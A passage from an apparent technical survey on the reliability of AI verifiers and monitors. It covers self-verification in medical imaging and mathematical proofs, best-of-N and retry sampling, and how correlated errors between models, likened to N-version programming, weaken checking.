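More specific information did make a difference. In a test with 40 images, five of the models checked claims that a marked area was left or right of the centre, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct 48% of the time with no extra information, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant. Even 57% is poor when the prompt practically contains the answer, so these models also had difficulty using the evidence they had.

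Jin and colleagues built a procedure called MirageCheck on this idea and applied it to answers the model had initially accepted. Suppose the question is where a scan shows fluid, and the proposed answer is the left lung.

In the Contrast step, the model answers the question again without access to the proposed answer and produces a rival answer, such as the right lung. Then, without access to the image, it writes a neutral question that would distinguish the two, such as "On which side is the fluid?" Next, in the Measure step, the same model receives the image and this question in a new conversation, without either answer, and records its observation. Finally, in the Bind step, it receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The program keeps the original answer only if the model chooses it.

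The rival answer doesn't count as a vote. Its purpose is to identify what the model needs to look for, which turns the check into a smaller task than the original question. On one of the five datasets, PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of rejecting more answers:

| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-verification | 72% | 15% |
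| Rejecting accepted answers at random | 66% | 23% |
| Rejecting answers that a blind second attempt contradicts | 65% | 19% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 31% |

Random rejection was set to withdraw as many acceptances as MirageCheck did, so the improvement doesn't come only from a stricter threshold. Extra computation doesn't explain it either. MirageCheck uses about nine requests to the model per question, but in a separate comparison, a majority vote among nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

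Across all five datasets, the average false acceptance rate fell from 71% to 45%, while false rejections rose from about 19% to 36%. (These figures average the results for each model. Averaging the results for each dataset gives a rate of 40% after the repair, although the two averages should agree.) If generators were right 41% of the time, as these were at the start of the five-round experiment, about 45% of accepted answers would be correct with ordinary self-verification and 50% with MirageCheck.

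Over five rounds, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, preventing the decline but barely improving accuracy. It also failed for one model, MedGemma, whose false acceptances increased on three of the five datasets. The method can help only when the image contains the deciding evidence, but many real diagnoses also depend on a patient's history or laboratory results.

### Separate roles in mathematics

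Self-verification has worked better in systems that write mathematical proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a procedure in which models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 checked and refined their proofs. The procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it.

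The best-documented example is Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its generator, verifier and reviser, which all use the same underlying model. The verifier checks each proposed proof and passes those with minor flaws to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). The process continues until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, it can report that it found no solution.

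Feng and colleagues chose this design because the model could detect flaws it had missed while writing, once they separated its final proof from its earlier reasoning and gave it suitable instructions. They suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. In the second case, the model would be anchoring on its reasoning as well as its answer.

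On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. Deep Think, Google's system without the separate roles, used the same underlying model and scored lower at every amount of computing tested. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were right.

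These comparisons largely meet Huang and colleagues' objection that self-correction should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computing. The comparison between Aletheia and Deep Think is less convincing. Deep Think solved only 8 of 13 research problems with about twice as much computing, but Feng and colleagues had selected those problems because Aletheia solved them. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia could not.

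Separate roles may help more in mathematics because checking a proof is a different task from finding one. The verifier can test whether each step follows from the last, even if it could not have produced the argument. Checking where the fluid is on a scan requires a model to do almost exactly what it did to answer the question. The models in the proof systems are also far more capable than those in the medical study, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

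Aletheia was much less reliable on harder problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier approved solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of those solutions as right or wrong. Of these 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and only 13 solved the intended problem. The misreadings would be expected if the model interprets a question in the same convenient way when it generates an answer and when it checks one.

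Low accuracy among accepted answers is partly unavoidable when the generator can solve so few of the problems. Repeated attempts lower it further, because each wrong proof gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its judgements are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five wrong proofs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. For comparison, Aletheia returned a flawed proof for about 22% of the Erdős problems it did not solve correctly.

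*QED* (2026) reports a better result with another system that separates the two roles. It does so because a verifier that shares the prover's context can fall into circular reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs for research problems proposed by experts, and the same model, acting as verifier, accepted 17 of them. Experts agreed that all 17 were correct. Because the sample is so small, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. The verifier may also have rejected some correct proofs among the other 197.

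## Using a separate verifier model

Developers can also have a different model check the output. A separate verifier may have knowledge that the generator lacks, and it may not make the same mistake when it works through the question. Some developers train a model specifically for verification, and others prompt a general-purpose model.

### Kinds of verifier

Trained verifiers for mathematics go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). As *V-STaR* (2024) describes the method, the generator writes many solutions to each training problem, and each is labelled right or wrong. A language model, the verifier, then learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution. For a new problem, the generator again writes many solutions, the verifier estimates the probability that each is correct, and a program picks the highest-scoring one.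 This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that using a verifier improved results on grade-school maths problems, and that this method benefited more from extra training data than ordinary training of the generator did.

This kind of verifier is called an outcome verifier because its training labels usually depend only on the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the verifier learns to accept it.

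Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a process verifier on labels for each step of a solution, up to the first wrong one. The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since thirty steps at 0.98 give 0.55.

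Step labels are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to generate them automatically. As a result, many process verifiers learn to predict whether a step could still lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is correct.

A prompted verifier needs no special training. It receives the question, the answer and some instructions, usually writes out its reasoning, and returns a verdict or a score. The scores can be coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that programs usually keep only the most probable score, so complex solutions often get the same score. Suppose the verifier gives one solution a 60% chance of deserving 8 out of 10 and a 40% chance of deserving 9, and a second solution a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 7. Both receive an 8, although their averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

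These kinds overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, describes trained verifiers that write their verdicts as text, including one that gives a reason before its verdict on each step.

### Verifying across model families

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, compared prompted verifiers on nine benchmarks, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 21 had received further training and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. They told each verifier in the prompt that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer.

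Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from using a verifier in the same family, and most from using one in a different family. Models that were better at answering questions were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family and slightly fewer of those from other families.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts practical results by having generators try again, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer. Across 144 pairs of models, the predicted and actual improvements corresponded more closely as the number of attempts rose.

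The researchers also measured how similar the models' solutions were, by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. When the two models came from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

This leniency could come from a shared way of reasoning, but it could also arise because the models are accurate. Two accurate models write similar solutions because both are usually right, and their few errors may be subtle ones that any verifier would struggle to catch. Jin and colleagues' study of medical images accounted for this and still found that models were more lenient towards their own errors.

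Differences in generator accuracy also complicate the results for strong models. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from a verifier, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. Many of the generators that a strong model checks from other families are weaker than itself, so they have more room to improve. This would make strong models look like better cross-family verifiers even if they had no bias towards their own answers.

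The study also counts some pairs of related models as cross-family, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. If verifiers are more lenient toward related models, the advantage of an unrelated verifier is larger than the study shows.

Newer models show a similar advantage for outside judges. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 produced candidate answers to questions from seven benchmarks. A panel of models from other families selected among them more accurately than DeepSeek did on six benchmarks and equally well on the other. The largest difference in accuracy was 83.3% against 63.3%. In another comparison, a panel of frontier models did better on all seven benchmarks than a generator judging its own candidates. But a panel combines several opinions, so these results don't show how much a single outside verifier would have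 helped.

### Why reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised their accuracy in generating answers by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When verifying their own answers, the trained models rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. Their verifier gain rose when they checked answers from other model families, especially for Qwen3.

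The researchers suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. They searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognize, another check that uses the same knowledge will find few more.

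This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because training also reduced Qwen2.5's gains from self-verification, even though Qwen2.5 hardly ever writes such phrases. The phrases also show only that a model appears to check its work, not whether the checks catch errors.

The type of question matters as well. Verification helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics, and least with questions about facts and science. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact takes almost the same knowledge as recalling it. Multiplying matrices also belonged to the group that benefited less, because the obvious way to check the result is to calculate it again. (A shortcut exists, which is to multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, but a model would have to think of it.)

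### Checking proofs by frontier models

Most of Lu and colleagues' questions have short answers that a program can mark. Proofs are harder to assess, because every step has to be correct and properly supported. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Mathematicians and other experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or made a claim without enough support. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

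Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. For each one, they reported the mean and the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. The figures below are calculated from those two means.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Share of accepted steps that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% |
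| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 60% |

Llama's checking adds only about 2 points to the 58% that accepting every step would give. Claude's main problem is leniency. Its sensitivity, d', is about 1.8, close to Gemini's 2.0, whereas Llama's is about 0.9. A stricter threshold or prompt might therefore improve Claude's results considerably, but would help Llama much less.

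A verifier can be too weak for a particular generator. A strong generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors look more like sound reasoning, and the verifier needs enough mathematical ability to tell whether each step follows. A trained verifier may also have learned from the mistakes of weaker models, which are a poor guide to those of stronger ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process verifier, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in an older benchmark with weaker generators, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues observe that prompted verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve difficult problems, and suggest that checking may require a certain level of that ability.

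The results on self-verification are mixed. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, which could reflect a preference for its own way of reasoning. It also caught its own errors less often than the other models' errors. But GPT-5 caught Gemini's errors least often too, so those errors seem to have been difficult to catch in general. Claude accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them, and all three models caught Claude's errors most often.

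The researchers also report that the three models were usually better at judging the steps in their own solutions than at producing correct ones. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers needn't be as powerful as generators. The standard is easy to meet, however, because a verifier that accepted every step would match the generator's accuracy. To exceed it, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

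Longer reasoning improved verification, raising gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped, probably because the model was too lenient each time.

Newer models still have this problem. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and flawed proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did about 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models. They also changed their verdicts more often when asked again.

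The choice of prompt made a large difference even for the strongest models. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject many correct proofs.

Better prompts also brought smaller models close to the performance of frontier models. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding system to search for prompts that direct a verifier to different kinds of mistake. Their final method collects 12 verdicts, some from a general prompt and some from specialized ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Unlike the repeated verdicts in Hard2Verify, these verdicts came from different instructions, which may be why combining them worked better. A verifier can therefore seem too weak to find an error when it only needs a prompt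 that directs it to that kind of mistake.

Smaller verifiers are still risky without this kind of preparation. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that several cheaper models were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models' solutions.

### Missing steps

Verifiers are especially likely to overlook what a solution leaves out. In one Hard2Verify problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. In another, Claude divided the problem into cases and ignored one. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted both steps.

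Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how often omissions and other kinds of error are detected. They took sound explanations of whether the behaviour in an image and its accompanying text was morally acceptable, then removed an important premise, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. The table gives detection rates for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for human readers.

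| Error in the explanation | Detected by models | Detected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 30–68% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 69% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 66% |

A reader can notice a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to detect an omission, the reader must know what should have been there. Even when the researchers asked for five separate verdicts on each explanation, only 42% of the omissions were detected by any of them.

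More specific instructions helped the verifier detect omissions. It detected 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, while false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20%. A prompt that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%, so it mostly made the verifier more likely to flag any explanation, sound or not.

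Some readers may have thought the missing premises too obvious to mention, and moral judgements about images are very different from mathematics. Naik and colleagues found a related problem in mathematical proofs. Verifiers sometimes repeated a faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes invented the missing justification themselves without reporting the gap. A verifier may overlook a gap that it can fill itself. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repairs were substantial.

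Strict verifiers can reject valid proofs, because every proof leaves something unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested four procedures on 21 research-level proofs. Three standard procedures repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over minor points. A stricter procedure, which examined each step and then confirmed any flaw it found, caught all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one valid proof for relying on a convention that a human expert had taken for granted. Because the test included only ten invalid proofs, the stricter procedure's true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 26%.

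### Choosing the best of many answers

Generators often produce a right answer given enough attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a test of tasks that models carry out on a computer, a perfect verifier choosing among all the attempts on the public leaderboard would succeed on 98.9% of tasks, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Actual verifiers identify only some of the right answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), accuracy with a trained verifier stopped improving at around 100 samples per problem, even though the share of problems with at least one right sample kept rising, to more than 95%.

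More samples can even reduce accuracy. Suppose that 30% of a generator's answers to a question are right, 69% are wrong in ways the verifier recognizes, and 1% contain an error that the verifier scores above every right answer. The best-scored of N answers is right only if the N answers include a right one and none of the misleading ones. The probability of this is

0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| Number of answers | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the best-scored answer is right |
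|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 5% |

After about ten answers, at least one is almost certainly right, so further answers mainly increase the chance that a wrong one fools the verifier. This verifier has an AUROC of 0.986, which means that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 times out of 70. A verifier with an excellent AUROC can therefore still choose badly among hundreds of answers.

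Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the more realistic case in which scores vary continuously. Let right and wrong answers have bell-shaped distributions of scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, additional samples help at first and eventually do harm. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

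N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7 when the means are 1 point apart and about 3,000 when they are 2 points apart. If the standard deviations are equal, more samples continue to help. The formula gives only a rough estimate of N*, because it ignores how often the generator is right.

Yano and colleagues then used six trained verifiers to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. The generators included old and fairly small models, such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear how common this decline is with current models.

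The researchers propose stopping sampling early. A program divides the scores into a higher and a lower group, treats the higher group as right answers, and uses the formula to estimate when further samples will do harm. With the verifier most affected by the problem, this improved accuracy on questions where extra samples were harmful. The method could fail if the verifier scores wrong answers higher on average than right ones, as it might with a popular misconception.

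### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Many systems return the first answer the verifier accepts instead of comparing scores. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an accepted answer to any one question is right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Across a set of questions, that chance falls with more attempts, because later acceptances come mostly from hard questions.

Verifier B, from the invented example at the start, accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose it checks answers to 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The generator gets the easy questions right on 70% of attempts and the hard ones right on 5%.

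| Maximum attempts per question | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Accepted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| 2 | 40 | 11 | 78% |
| 10 | 57 | 30 | 65% |

Whether ten attempts are better than one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts, and ten attempts are worse than returning nothing.

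Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. Their verifier was the tests that come with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and they used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. When errors carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even if computing was free.

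Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. As a result, some of them could not match the performance of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were allowed. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, and they leave open how the results would change if a language model wrote the tests.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics. When human experts re-examined answers that a verifier had accepted, they found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. Language models given the same task underestimated the number of errors. A system that retries should therefore record its rejected attempts, since an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt deserves less trust than one accepted on the first.

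## When the checker has learned from the same data

If a monitor and a generator tend to fail on the same questions, the monitor will miss many more of the generator's errors than its average error rate suggests. This is a particular risk with language models because developers train them on much the same web pages, books and code.

### The cost of failing on the same questions

Let g(x) be the probability that the generator answers question x wrongly, and m(x) the probability that the monitor would accept that wrong answer. The overall rate of undetected errors is

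E[g × m] = E[g] × E[m] + Cov(g, m),

where E means the average over all questions. The covariance, Cov(g, m), is the average of (g − E[g]) × (m − E[m]). It is positive if the monitor tends to be more lenient on the questions that the generator often gets wrong.

The formula assumes that, for any given question, the generator's error and the monitor's mistake are independent. Two separate runs of one model can meet this assumption even if both tend to fail on the same questions, because each run samples its tokens separately. A monitor that reads the generator's reasoning may not meet it, since a persuasive error in a particular attempt could also mislead the monitor.

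In an invented example, 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator errs | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Monitor would accept the error | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Undetected errors | 0.2% | 48% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.3%, but the true rate is 5.0%. The covariance accounts for the other 3.7 points. If tested on one wrong answer to each question, the monitor would accept 17% of them. In use, it accepts 64% of the wrong answers it receives, because most of them come from hard questions.

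More monitors of the same kind help much less than one might expect:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Undetected errors, if all failures were unrelated | Undetected errors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor accepts it | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| At least two of three monitors accept it | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| All three monitors accept it | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| All ten monitors accept it | Practically none | 0.6% |

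A majority vote among three monitors is worse than a single monitor here, because each one is more likely than not to accept an error on a hard question. Requiring all ten monitors to accept an answer reduces undetected errors but also rejects more right answers. If each monitor independently rejects 5% of right answers, ten together reject about 40%.

### Software written in independent versions

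Engineers studied this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Engineers calculating the reliability of such systems usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

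Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is unlikely to hold. They let θ(x) be the share of possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula with g and m both equal to θ. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

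Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally common and always apply to both coins, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin influences the other.

Such small differences matter a great deal in very reliable systems. Consider a hypothetical program that fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If five such programs failed independently, a vote among them would reduce failures more than 100,000-fold. With the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the reduction is only about 100-fold, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs instead of the five needed under independence.

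Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity could in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. In the example above, a monitor that accepted 17% of errors on average, but none on hard questions, would miss only 0.3% instead of 1.3%. However, it is hard to find a monitor that works best on the questions the generator most often gets wrong.

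### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were instructed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

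The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That total is about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

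About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the program had to use. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

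Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove individual faults more easily than common ones. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Their result comes from one small program, and supporters of the method disputed it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

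The programmers had varied backgrounds, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Correlated errors in language models are therefore not enough to show that shared training data caused them.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, systems that let a language model write and revise programs. They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

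The most common fault concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

Voting still helped, as single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for majority votes among three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs would normally outvote. Of the single programs, 56% made no mistakes, compared with 68% of the possible trios. No trio failed more than 419 times.

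Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the loss more broadly, with 224 programming problems and 12 mostly small or older models. They compared the benefit of majority voting with the benefit it would have had if failures were independent:

| Programs in each vote | Three programs | Five programs |
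|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% of the possible benefit | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| From GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures | 59% | 69% |

Using different models helped much more than using different prompts. But even the most reliable pair did slightly worse than its stronger member, GPT-OSS, did alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore underestimate how much programs have in common.

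### Agreement between models' wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison for question answering in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They used more than 350 models in total, mainly from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

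| | Stanford (HELM) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 33% | 13% |

A checker misses more errors when it tends to make the same ones as the model it checks. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of four-option questions, and the second accepts the first's answer if it would have chosen the same one. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both would be wrong on 9% of questions and agree on a third of those, so 3% of answers would be undetected errors. If both were wrong on 20% of questions and agreed on 60% of those, the rate would be 12%. The rate therefore depends on how often both models are wrong as well as how often they agree when they are.

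Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with the models' characteristics. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher between models from the same developer and about 8 points higher between models with the same basic architecture. On the Stanford leaderboard, agreement was only 2 points higher between models from the same developer, but accuracy made a large difference. Two models of average accuracy would agree on an estimated 60% of the questions that both got wrong, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on an estimated 74%. The recorded characteristics explained 34% to 61% of the variation in agreement across the study's three datasets.

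Models from different developers can give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These shared errors also distort evaluations. When one model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared errors as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had answered wrongly. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates of each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers, because separate tests of the two models don't capture the covariance between their errors.

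### Adjusting similarity for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that both models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would have. For questions with k options, it is

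a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. If both are 0.7 and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Observed agreement of 0.70 then gives a CAPA of 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

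They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a stronger generator will make fewer errors, but a stronger verifier will be more likely to share the errors that remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programming, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

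Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend. Where the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the right answer, so they are marked wrong on the same questions. If 3% of the key is wrong, those questions can make up at most 6% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to 30% for a model that scores 90%. More accurate models would then seem to share more errors even if their real errors were unrelated.

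In the later programming study, by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models instead had more distinctive failures, perhaps because the weaker ones shared simple faults that the stronger ones avoided. For example, 254 programs for one problem were too slow in the same way, and four models wrote 209 of them. The studies also measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Whether errors become more alike as models improve may therefore depend on the task.

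### Difficulty, missing knowledge and learned falsehoods

Two models can get the same question wrong because it is hard, because both lack the necessary knowledge, or because both have learned the same falsehood. Long multiplication is hard for any model without a calculator, but two models that make a mistake will usually get different wrong numbers. A monitor that solves the problem again will therefore often detect a disagreement.

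When a model and its monitor both lack a fact, whether the monitor catches the error depends on how it checks. Two models that haven't learned someone's birthday will probably guess different dates, so comparing their answers would reveal the problem. But if the monitor only receives one date and has to judge whether it is right, it has nothing to compare the date with, and its verdict depends mainly on how readily it accepts answers.

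With a learned falsehood, both models tend to give the same wrong answer, and neither comparison nor direct judgement will expose it.

| Cause | Separate answers from the two models | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| A hard question | Usually differ | Solving it again or in smaller steps |
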